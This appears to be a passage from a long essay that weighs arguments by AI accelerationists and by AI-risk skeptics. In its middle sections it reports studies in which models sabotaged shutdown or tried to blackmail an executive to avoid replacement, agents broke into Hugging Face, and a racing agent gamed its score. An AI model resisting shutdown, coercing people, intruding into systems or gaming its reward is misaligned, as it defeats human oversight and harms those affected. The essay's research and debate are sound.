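Critics object to the movements' unsupported claims as well as their insults. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, called *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* "declaration, not science" and complained that Andreessen cites 56 allies and nobody who disagrees with him. That is a fair description of the manifesto, but less fair to Andreessen's June 2023 essay or the e/acc founders' 2022 *Notes*, which do contain arguments, though some are bad.

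### Checking what "we believe"

Roughly a hundred sentences in Andreessen's manifesto begin with "We believe". Somebody who writes "We believe markets lift people out of poverty" makes one claim about markets and another about his own beliefs. Only the first needs evidence, and readers who feel invited to join the "we" may not ask for it. In a manifesto, this form is only weak evidence of carelessness, so whether the claims hold up matters more.

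Andreessen writes that Americans emit less carbon per head than they did a hundred years ago. This is true of emissions inside the United States, but he gives no source and leaves out that the population has tripled, so total emissions, which are what affect the climate, have more than doubled.

Andreessen's boldest claim is that more technology can solve any material problem. He supports it with a list of problems and the inventions that solved them, such as starvation and the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yield crops from the 1960s). Half a dozen successes can't establish a claim about every problem, especially when he picked them himself. Marcus names some failures that Andreessen leaves out, including Chernobyl and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around 1960. He also points out that airworthiness regulation helps keep flying safe. Andreessen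 could correctly reply that people have fixed many of technology's failures with better technology. But those fixes usually came after someone was hurt, so they offer little reassurance to people who fear extinction.

Marcus is careless in places too. He gives the manifesto's length as 11,000 words, about twice the real figure. He also says Andreessen cites no empirical study, although Andreessen describes a finding by the economist William Nordhaus.

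Andreessen's list of "patron saints" is a poor substitute for citations. Without titles, a list of names doesn't let a reader check a claim against a specific passage, as a citation does. Nor will everyone on the list turn readers into techno-optimists, as he promises. Bertrand Russell, who is on the list, published a manifesto with Albert Einstein in 1955 warning that nuclear weapons might put an end to the human race. John von Neumann, also on the list, published the essay "Can We Survive Technology?" the same year. Someone who read them on Andreessen's advice might come away more worried about existential risk, which he lists as an enemy.

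Andreessen also borrows a passage without naming its author, calling it only a paraphrase of "a manifesto of a different time and place". He writes that beauty exists only in struggle and that technology must be a violent assault on the unknown. The source is Marinetti's Futurist Manifesto of 1909, which has "poetry" where Andreessen has "technology". Two points later, Marinetti glorifies war as "the world's only hygiene", and in 1919 he helped to write the first programme of Italian Fascism. Andreessen praises neither war nor Fascism, and he admits to paraphrasing, so this is neither plagiarism nor a sign of secret sympathies. But a reader who doesn't recognise the words would have to guess their author from the 56 names Andreessen lists, and can't judge how much of the original he wants to keep.

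### Two claims with support

Andreessen's best evidence is a finding he cites from Nordhaus, that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value and the other 98% goes to society. Andreessen concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio" and finishes with "QED", as mathematicians do at the end of a proof.

The figure is real. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American businesses outside farming kept a minuscule fraction of the gain from new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers got most of the benefit. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, gives the innovators' share as 2.2%. They keep about 7% at first, and that share shrinks over time. The summary uses the estimate to question the late-1990s valuations of technology companies, which would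 have been plausible if entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the gains. It thus used the finding to caution technology investors, one of whom later cited it as praise.

Andreessen's proof lacks the premise that a technology's gains outweigh its harms. Nordhaus's estimate of how producers and consumers divide the gains leaves out harm to anyone else. Leaded petrol, for example, benefited oil companies and drivers but damaged children's brains. The 2% share that Nordhaus found for producers is also an average, so it doesn't show how much the makers of any one technology will get. Competition, rather than generosity, limits what firms keep, so "philanthropic" is the wrong word for them.

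His other supported claim is that comparative advantage, in a properly free market, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them can make every good with less labour. Each does best by concentrating on the goods it gives up least to produce. By the same reasoning, people could find work alongside an AI that was better than them at every task, because the AI's time would be worth more on other tasks.

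Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar's worth of computing lets an AI write 100 letters or check 10 forms, and that a person takes an hour to write one letter or check one form. Checking a form means giving up ten letters for the AI but only one for the person, so the person should check forms. But nobody will pay the person more than ten cents an hour, because the AI can check a form for ten cents. Ricardo's principle therefore shows which job the person should do, but not that the job will pay enough to live on. His model also assumes that everybody has work, so it can't prove that they will.

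Horses are one example. Americans kept about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull, but for most jobs they cost more to keep than their work was worth.

People would do better if computing stayed scarce, because AI would then be expensive to use. Computing may well stay scarce, but Andreessen's guarantee depends on it and he doesn't mention it. He had made a fuller case in the June essay, where he argues that machines lower prices, that lower prices leave people with more to spend, and that their spending creates new jobs. He adds that the world had more jobs at higher wages in 2019 than ever before. He also considers the objection that AI might replace all human labour, and answers that entrepreneurs would then hire "as many people and AI as they could" to meet the new demand, which assumes that people would still be worth hiring.

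Even if Andreessen is right about both profits and jobs, he has given no reason to think that AI can't kill everyone.

### Measuring one-sidedness

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to measure what Marcus complained about. He took 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two each by seven prominent executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Andreessen. He labelled sentences that express great trust in technology as a solution to social problems and sentences that contradict it. He also labelled the ways in which the authors responded to concerns about AI. He then worked out totals for and against the doctrine per 1,000 words, giving some labels double weight, and calculated two scores:

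adherence = total for − total against

balance = smaller total ÷ (total for + total against)

A text with 10 for and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

Both of Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in their enthusiasm. The manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledged no concerns, and its language was the most dismissive. Other authors were also one-sided. Altman's 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* was scored as strongly in favour and unbalanced, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily the other way. The 13 texts that acknowledged a risk always went on to justify it, play it down or offer a solution.

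The scores don't measure whether an author gives reasons. Pérez-Urbina gives technology one point when an author refutes a concern and two when the author dismisses it, so an author who carefully refuted every worry about AI would look one-sided. So would one whose evidence happened to support one side. Pérez-Urbina doesn't mention anyone else checking his labels, and he says his paper opposes the doctrine he was looking for.

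Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the manifesto with texts from two groups that Andreessen would disagree with. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it. DAIR, a research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, concentrates on harms that AI already does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each author foresaw, which values and groups each favoured, what role each gave science, and how much room each left for human choice. They concluded that all three are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy.

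That is a loose use of "deterministic", since a doctor who says an infection will be fatal without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. The comparison also covers only one text from each camp, has no scoring scheme, and attributes to Andreessen the phrase "intelligence multiplier", which isn't in the manifesto. It is still a useful check on partisanship, because a reader who thinks less of Andreessen for allowing only one good path should look for the same habit in his opponents.

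### The June essay's arguments

Both of Andreessen's texts came out as one-sided, but only in the June essay does he argue that catastrophe won't happen. His main argument in the a16z essay goes like this:

1. Animals and people want to survive and compete because billions of years of evolution made them that way.
2. AI is mathematics and code, and it isn't alive.
3. So AI has no goals or desires of its own.
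4. So it won't decide to kill anyone.

The best reply is that a machine can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program will take an opponent's queen without wanting to in the human sense. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both would help it succeed. If he is right, people have to worry about an AI system's goals and capabilities, and its lack of an evolutionary past offers little protection.

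In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, tested this by giving several models a series of maths problems and warning them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when they made it clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths. The models may have been trying to finish their work rather than to survive, but Omohundro's argument predicts that systems will resist shutdown for that reason.

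The same year, Anthropic let 16 models read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that an executive planned to replace the models and was having an affair. Several, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, tried to blackmail him in most runs. Anthropic had designed the story to leave them few other ways to protect themselves, so the results don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a real company.

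After these reports, Andreessen can't rely on the third step in the sense that matters. He could still say that the systems got their goals from people's instructions and training, and that people can improve both. That position is respectable, but it makes safety depend on how well engineers do their job, whereas he had called the fear a "category error", meaning that the question doesn't arise.

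Andreessen's argument also leaves out people who want to cause a catastrophe. In April 2023, two months before the essay, somebody instructed a program called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. Whether it wanted to succeed had nothing to do with its failure, and a much more capable system given the same instructions could be dangerous. Andreessen proposes using existing laws and defensive AI against criminal uses of AI, but this doesn't cover a crime that leaves nobody alive to prosecute it.

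His second argument is that the fear is unscientific. He asks what hypothesis the people he calls "Baptists" could test, what would show that they were wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He says they mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right that this is a bad answer. Some of them can also explain any result, because they treat an AI's good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something.

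Nobody can safely test whether AI will kill everyone, but researchers can test the predictions behind that fear. Palisade's shutdown experiment could have found that models comply when told to allow a shutdown, and those from Google and Anthropic did. As for knowing when danger is near, Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that set out capabilities at which it would need stronger safeguards. Andreessen's forecast has the same problem as his opponents', since he doesn't say what a machine would have to do to convince him that it had goals.

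His third argument is about Baptists and bootleggers, a pairing that the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983. Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. He says that the big banks turned the law to their own advantage and are now "much, much larger". The total assets of the four largest grew by about half between 2010 and mid-2023, but the American economy grew by about four-fifths in dollar terms, so the banks shrank relative to it. A better example would be the many American states where a company needs a permit to build a hospital and existing hospitals can object.

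Regulatory capture is a real risk, and anyone proposing to license AI companies should explain how to avoid it. But weighing that risk against the danger the rules are meant to prevent requires an estimate of the danger. Andreessen recognises this, writing that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He also suggests that anyone with a salary or grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard his own motives are suspect too, since TIME reports, citing The Information, that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

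The essay gets worse when Andreessen turns to the motives of people who fear extinction. He says he wouldn't normally question motives, but does so here because their position is extreme and already includes calls for violence. He probably has in mind a March 2023 article in which Yudkowsky said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that breaks an international ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. The proposal is frightening, but it is about governments enforcing a treaty, and most people who signed that spring's warnings never endorsed it.

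Andreessen then compares concern about AI to apocalyptic cults. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and inserts his own words in brackets to make it fit. For example, he adds "the arrival of AI" after "a coming fundamental transformation of society". With different insertions, the definition would also fit his manifesto, in which he promises an "intelligence takeoff" and a machine of abundance that never stops, so it can't show which side is a cult.

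### From thermodynamics to a duty

The e/acc founders have the most ambitious argument of all. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they begin with physics and end with what people ought to do:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy, roughly disorder. This is dissipative adaptation.
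2. So the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.
3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are increasingly good ways of capturing it.
4. Control from above reduces the variety that such systems need in order to adapt.
5. So people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process to go faster.

The founders credit the first step to the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed dissipative adaptation as a partial explanation of how lifelike behaviour might arise from lifeless matter. He built on a result by Gavin Crooks about systems in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature T:

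probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = exp(Q / kT)

Here Q is the heat the process releases and k is a constant of nature. The ratio grows exponentially with the heat, which is presumably where the founders got the word "exponentially". But Crooks compared a process with its own reverse. His equation explains why the pieces of a dropped vase won't leap back together, without implying that vases are likely to fall.

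In a 2015 paper, England went further and compared two outcomes from the same starting point. He showed that their relative likelihood depends on how much energy the system absorbs on the way, how much energy each final state contains, and how easily the system can reach it. So absorbing more energy makes an outcome more likely only if the other factors don't outweigh it. In 2021 he and his colleagues reported that a swarm of simple robots settled into the patterns of movement that jostled them least. His work therefore supports only a tendency in some driven systems, a much weaker claim than the founders' second step.

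Extending the argument to life is also doubtful. England calculated in 2013 that anything that copies itself must release a minimum amount of heat. It doesn't follow that releasing more heat makes something better at copying itself, and a bacterium that wastes its food will often lose out to one that uses it efficiently.

For the fourth step, the founders use a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which they take to mean that a population adapts faster when its members differ more in fitness. This is roughly true, and it is a sensible reason to let many companies try many things. But natural selection works by eliminating failures while the rest of the population carries on. If one company's failure could kill everyone, no survivors would be left to adapt. The founders assume that AI can't fail in this way, but that is the question at issue.

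Philosophers would attack the last step first. In 1739 David Hume observed that writers on morality often move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the change. The founders do the same. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the problem in a comment about a doctor who won't treat a patient's cancer, on the grounds that the will of the universe is for her body to nourish younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about the chemistry of decay, it doesn't follow that she should die.

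The founders move from describing the universe to telling people what to aim for, and a change of wording makes that step look smaller than it is. They first write that the universe favours turning free energy into entropy. Hardly anyone would call that a goal, since a forest fire does it very quickly and nobody thinks we are morally obliged to help it. When they tell people what to aim for, they write instead of converting free energy to "utility", a word for something worth having.

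If physics made the founders' preferred future so likely, that future wouldn't need much help. The founders could answer that the tendency is only statistical and that people can still spoil that future, for example with bad regulation. But then people have a choice, and they need a reason to prefer it. The best reason would be that it contains more knowledge and happiness, which is a value judgement that anyone could accept without the physics.

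The founders also say nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning a powerful AI with no inner experience. They think consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold, and that unconscious minds would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no evidence for either claim. If consciousness always comes with high intelligence, there will be no highly intelligent zombies to compete with. If it doesn't, the founders have to explain what advantage it gives, since an unconscious system that made all the same decisions would compete just as well.

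Conscious AI might not be good for humans either. The founders write that evolution will favour higher forms of intelligence. People who fear AI mostly agree that a more intelligent competitor would have the advantage, and they fear AI for that reason.

### Answering objections

Andreessen discussed his critics' objections to the June essay, which counts in his favour on Anderson's test of responsibility. Aarthi and Sriram's podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all* advertises his responses to critiques, and its subjects include AI processes that get out of control and the paperclip machine. But he has mostly answered in friendly company, where a host may ask a hard question but is less likely to insist on an answer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the host says he generally agrees with Andreessen about AI but tries to push him. In fasterplease's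 *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the interviewer says he has yet to find a word in the manifesto he disagrees with.

In his 2023 conversation with Lex Fridman, Verdon called estimates of the probability of doom sloppy. He argued that evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures, so they overlook the ways things could go well. He may be right that such numbers are unreliable, but an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. He also gave no reason to think that fear distorts people's forecasts more than hope does, which matters because he runs a company that depends on AI's success.

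On the same programme he gave a better reason for caring about energy than the will of the universe, since it treats energy as a measure that people choose. He argued that happiness, which effective altruists try to increase, is a poor measure of progress because people could raise it with drugs, whereas a civilisation's energy use is objective. But energy use can be hard to fake and still be a poor measure of progress, since a country's use may soar during a war.

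Connor Leahy pressed Verdon harder in their debate in early 2024. He asked whether any technology should be banned, using extreme examples such as a way to destroy the universe and the free publication of fighter-jet designs. They also argued about whether people can derive what they should do from facts about nature. Verdon relied heavily on the dangers of central control, consistent with what he wrote in 2022. Those dangers are a serious consideration in deciding who should have the power to ban things, but they don't settle Leahy's question, because someone who distrusts governments can still think some technologies should be banned.

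By July 2026 Verdon had, to his credit, softened "Accelerate or die" when Hsu questioned him. Andreessen's public case has changed as well. The description of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) has him saying that "AI utopians and doomers" both expect change too quickly, because eight billion people make the world messy. This is more plausible than the "intelligence takeoff" he expected in 2023, and hard to reconcile with it. In May the notes to *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026) still described him as confident that AI's long-term effects will be overwhelmingly positive. Slow adoption is a reason for some optimism, since it would give people more time to notice and fix problems. But it doesn't replace his old argument that AI has no goals, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before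 the public had a chance to adopt them.

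## Skeptics and optimists who argue their case, and their ties to the movements

Several computer scientists and a well-known psychologist have argued better than Andreessen or Verdon that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, and they give reasons that readers can examine. They disagree with each other on many points, including how capable AI already is. One has campaigned alongside Andreessen, but most have no known connection with him or with e/acc.

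### Six cases against catastrophe

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both now fear the technology they helped to invent. LeCun thinks that large language models are a dead end, because they learn mostly from text and can't plan or grasp how the physical world works. He argues that machines as capable as people will need a different design, and that engineers will build goals and limits into them and improve them gradually, as they did with jet engines. But choosing the right goals and limits is the hard part. OpenAI's boat-racing program was designed to maximise its score, and it did so by circling and hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

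LeCun has also underestimated language models. He told Lex Fridman in 2022 that text alone would not teach a model that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, models were getting such questions right. He still rejects language models as a route to human-level AI. At the end of 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs to build systems that learn how the physical world works.

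In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what AI can do from what people use it for. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, which would give people time to find and fix its faults. They also doubt that anyone would put an AI in charge of something vital before it had proved itself in less important work. Dean Ball (2026), in *2023: Or, Why I am Not a Doomer*, explains that by "normal" they mean that AI fits the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, which is wild, not boring or predictable, but leaves people some influence over the result.

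Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest where AI can do damage before anyone decides to rely on it. For example, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people found the intruders and stopped them, as they usually do after a computer break-in. But according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. AI companies can also use their own systems for AI research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

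Nora Belrose, who then led research at the non-profit EleutherAI into what goes on inside AI models, published *AI Is Easy to Control* with the researcher Quintin Pope in November 2023. They argued that developers have far more power over an AI than parents have over a child, because developers can read and change every number inside it and test it in thousands of invented situations. They put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who takes that risk much more seriously, replied that their argument might hold for language models but not for future systems that learn by trial and error as people do. Developers can also read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean, and in the 2025 shutdown and blackmail tests, models behaved in ways their developers hadn't intended. Belrose and Pope made their estimate before companies had agents that could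 work alone for hours, so it isn't much evidence about the risk from those agents.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, doubts that there could be a machine like the one in the usual story about AI risk, which can outwit everyone but doesn't see that people who ask for paperclips don't want to die for them. In a 2019 New York Times article, she argued that a machine couldn't have the one ability without the other, because common sense, goals and understanding depend on one another. Her opponents answer that the machine may understand what people want and not care, as a swindler understands what his victims want. Mitchell has since worked mostly on how to test what AI systems understand, and she warns that high benchmark scores can mislead. That is a good reason to distrust grand claims about AI, but a system can be dangerous without understanding much.

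Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has a higher opinion of today's AI. Mounk, who interviews him in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, says Kaplan has suggested that it may already amount to something like AGI. Kaplan can't rule out that AI will wipe out humanity, but he likens the idea to hostile aliens landing tomorrow. He calls it "a made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films, unlike biological or nuclear war. The comparison is poor because several companies are trying to build machines that surpass people, whereas nobody is working to bring hostile aliens here. Films also don't explain why Hinton believes the story, though they may explain why the public finds it easy to imagine.

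Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argues that intelligence and the desire for power are separate. He says evolution gave humans both, but an engineer can build one without the other. Readers of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, complained in 2022 about his description of a tool with "an alpha-male lust for domination" (in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*). People who fear AI mostly rely on Omohundro's argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and preserve itself, which they call instrumental convergence, rather than predicting any such lust.

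In 2026, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't foreseen how recklessly companies would release them, according to a Chinese summary of his views, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and he wants independent oversight and human control. But in Pinker (2026), *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he stands by his claim that most of the extinction scenarios are "preposterous".

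Evidence against one of these cases need not weaken the others. LeCun thinks today's systems are too limited to be dangerous, while Kaplan thinks they may already be about as capable as people, so a breakthrough in language models would weaken LeCun's case but not Kaplan's. Evidence that capable systems tend to seek power would weaken Pinker's case more than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which relies on people keeping control of how they use AI.

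### Optimists who give reasons

People can want AI to arrive quickly without arguing as Andreessen does in the manifesto. Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, starts from nearly the same views. He believes technology has been overwhelmingly good for people and regards building tools as a duty to ancestors and descendants. But he also treats alignment as a serious problem and says exactly which of his opponents' assumptions he rejects.

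He objects to the assumption that a superintelligence could do anything, then corrects himself, saying that most people in AI safety are "much too smart" to claim that. He complains instead that they are vague about what such a system could do. When someone asks how it would manage a particular feat, he says, they answer that of course it could, since it's superintelligent.

Ball is right that this answer is circular, but people who fear extinction can point to particular abilities instead. A system that could break into most computers and design a new virus would be dangerous even if it did everything else badly.

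Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued in March 2023 that nobody can foresee where such a large change will lead, and that societies should go ahead with AI anyway. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that not knowing what will happen is no reason to think it will be fine. In *Thursday assorted links* (2023), on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen called the reply "a gross misrepresentation" and listed points he said Alexander had ignored, including that AI is coming whatever anyone says, that China matters enormously, and that people can't improve AI's safety much until they have seen more of it.

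Cowen has a point about safety research, since researchers learned about shutdown sabotage by testing models capable of it. His point about China is a reason to keep up with a rival, but it doesn't make the technology less dangerous for the country that wins.

Venkatesh Rao, a writer known for the blog Ribbonfarm, supported a slowdown on accelerationist grounds ten days after Amodei called for one. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a soldiers' saying that people who move carefully finish sooner. Even an accelerationist who doesn't fear extinction has a selfish reason to prevent an AI disaster, because one could turn the public against the technology. After the Chernobyl accident, Italians voted against nuclear power and their government closed its plants. Like Buterin, Rao disagrees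 with the manifesto's view that any deceleration leads to deaths.

### Letters, employers and money

The clearest tie between a skeptic and the movements is a letter. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Within days, two open letters appeared defending open-source AI (models that anyone can download and alter).

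Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published one of the two letters on 31 October. Its signatories admitted that people can misuse open models, but argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. LeCun signed it, as did Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main AI research team. On 3 November Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, published the other, which asked Biden not to restrict open-source AI. Andreessen, Horowitz and LeCun signed it, and LeCun seems to be the only skeptic discussed here who did.

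The letter to Biden falsely stated that recent advances had "resolved" the problem that AI models are black boxes whose reasoning nobody can follow. Researchers who study how models work internally objected that they had not solved it. LeCun shares responsibility for the claim because he signed the letter, and he had the expertise to know better.

LeCun and Andreessen were also linked through Meta. Andreessen has sat on its board since 2008, and in 2023 Meta was giving away its Llama models, so both men had an interest in keeping such releases legal. But LeCun had supported open research for years and would probably have opposed restrictions anyway.

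The other ties are weaker, and some are to people who fear catastrophe. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with several people who wrote AI 2027, a forecast with an ending in which AI kills nearly everyone, to set out what both groups agree on. Pope has published criticisms of Yudkowsky on LessWrong, and Belrose argued against a pause on the Effective Altruism Forum. Open Philanthropy, the foundation close to effective altruism, reportedly funded research she led at EleutherAI. Pinker once debated alongside the writer Matt Ridley, one of Andreessen's "patron saints", but the debate was about whether humanity's best days lie ahead. None of the skeptics or optimists in this table is on Andreessen's list.

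| Who | Ties to the movements | Ties to people who fear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Signed the letter to Biden with Andreessen; worked for Meta, where Andreessen is a director | Shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | None known; they reject utopian as well as dystopian views of AI | Joint article with authors of AI 2027 |
| Belrose and Pope | None known | Wrote for LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum |
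| Mitchell | None known; debated alongside LeCun in 2023 | Debated against Bengio |
| Kaplan | None known | None known |
| Pinker | Debated alongside Ridley | Admires Alexander and supports the original aims of effective altruism |
| Ball | Calls himself a techno-optimist; served in the White House while Sacks was an adviser there | None known |
| Cowen | Interviewed Andreessen on his podcast in 2022 | Long-running public disagreement with Alexander |
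| Rao | Wrote a 2015 essay series with support from Andreessen's firm | Supports the pacing that Amodei called for |

### The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

A skeptic outside the movements can still face complaints about how he argues. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate, telling him he had done enough calling people "paranoid and preposterous". In another post he accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people fear AI only because they are male, and that nobody can trust them because they lead "unconventional lifestyles".

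Pinker declined the debate six days later. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote reward zingers and don't show what is true. (When Mitchell and LeCun took part in one in 2023, about three per cent of the audience moved to their side.) He apologised for any inadvertent offence, denied ever criticising Alexander, and said attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

Pinker's record gives each of them some support. He doesn't seem to have insulted Alexander personally. But in a passage that Cowen quoted with approval in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker wrote that people who fear AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit was adding one dubious assumption to another, which is a fair criticism because readers can count the assumptions in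 any particular argument, but the aside about membership gives them nothing to check. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he found it telling that "techno-prophets" don't imagine AI developing along female lines, which comes close to the remark that Alexander complained of.

*Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* reproduces an earlier passage in which the philosopher Émile Torres accused Pinker of attacking "a small village of straw men" in the book. The biologist Jerry Coyne defended Pinker in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Coyne said that Pinker and Torres simply disagreed about AI, and that the supposed errors were mainly quotations that, according to Torres, misrepresented the people quoted. Coyne treated this as minor, but if Torres was right about the quotations, it matters, because quoting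 people out of context is on Anderson's list of reasons to doubt a speaker's honesty.

Alexander soon answered Pinker's letter with one of his own. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", but only after addressing the arguments, as Lewis would have advised. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can grow without limit. He said that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

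Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever "intelligent" means exactly, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any given test, so a model that does well at trivia will usually do well at programming too. He also recalled a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

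This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing. It doesn't answer the point about experiment, since even a brilliant chemist has to wait to see whether a drug works. A general factor also wouldn't show that a more capable system will seek power, so it doesn't refute Pinker's argument about domination, although instrumental convergence is still a challenge to that argument.

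Alexander also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took part in the discussion, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that in 2022 Pinker and Marcus were more struck by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. Later models stopped making those mistakes. In 2023 Pinker wrote that he doubted AI would improve exponentially. Alexander treats this as a forecast that progress would stall, which is unfair, because a technology can improve a great deal without improving exponentially. But Alexander's general complaint is sound, and Pinker has admitted underestimating the models.

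Alexander's motives weren't purely scholarly. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and said he had wanted to read Pinker's words back to him and watch him "squirm". He was partly joking, but wanting to make Pinker squirm is a good reason for Pinker to turn down the invitation.

Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opens with the extermination scene from AI 2027, which is a better target than the paperclip machine because it was offered as a serious forecast. He then writes that Alexander has given no dates for extinction, but that the forecast's most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". That is misleading, because 2027 was the most likely year for somebody to build AGI. In the scene that Pinker himself quotes, AI kills people in mid-2030.

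In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, Pinker wins by two and a half points to one. Robbins notes that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Pinker dismisses extinction percentages as "moods with decimal points". He also thinks people are protected because AI depends on them for chips and electricity, whereas Alexander expects people to hand those jobs over to machines. This disagreement is about what companies and governments will do, and neither a psychologist nor a psychiatrist has special authority on that.

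Pinker now does fairly well on Anderson's test of whether a speaker answers objections, since he has replied to his critic twice and conceded a mistake. He was still making his case on 27 November, on a podcast Michael Shermer released as *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). Alexander has also had to answer for his own conduct, after Cowen complained about it in 2023.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who doubts the extinction warnings, has drawn a similar complaint. He argued in the New York Times that AI company leaders speak in apocalyptic terms because rationalists always talk that way about AI, not because they have seen evidence that the public hasn't. Singal, who admits to donating to effective altruist causes, calls this "the Weirdo Argument". Newport's point is a reasonable reply to anyone who says insiders must know something terrible, because it offers another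 explanation for how they talk. It would be Bulverism if he used it against the reasons they give. Singal's objection to Newport's contrast between the rationalists and the calmer Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on, is stronger.

### More than two camps

Commentators often divide people who talk about AI into accelerationists and doomers. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, criticise a different pair of labels, "Ethics" for people worried about present harms such as biased software, and "Alignment" for people worried about losing control of AI. They find that the camps overlap and disagree internally, and that many people fit neither. People differ, for example, over whether intelligence can be quantified, whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether openly released models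 are dangerous, and yes-or-no answers to these four questions alone allow sixteen combinations.

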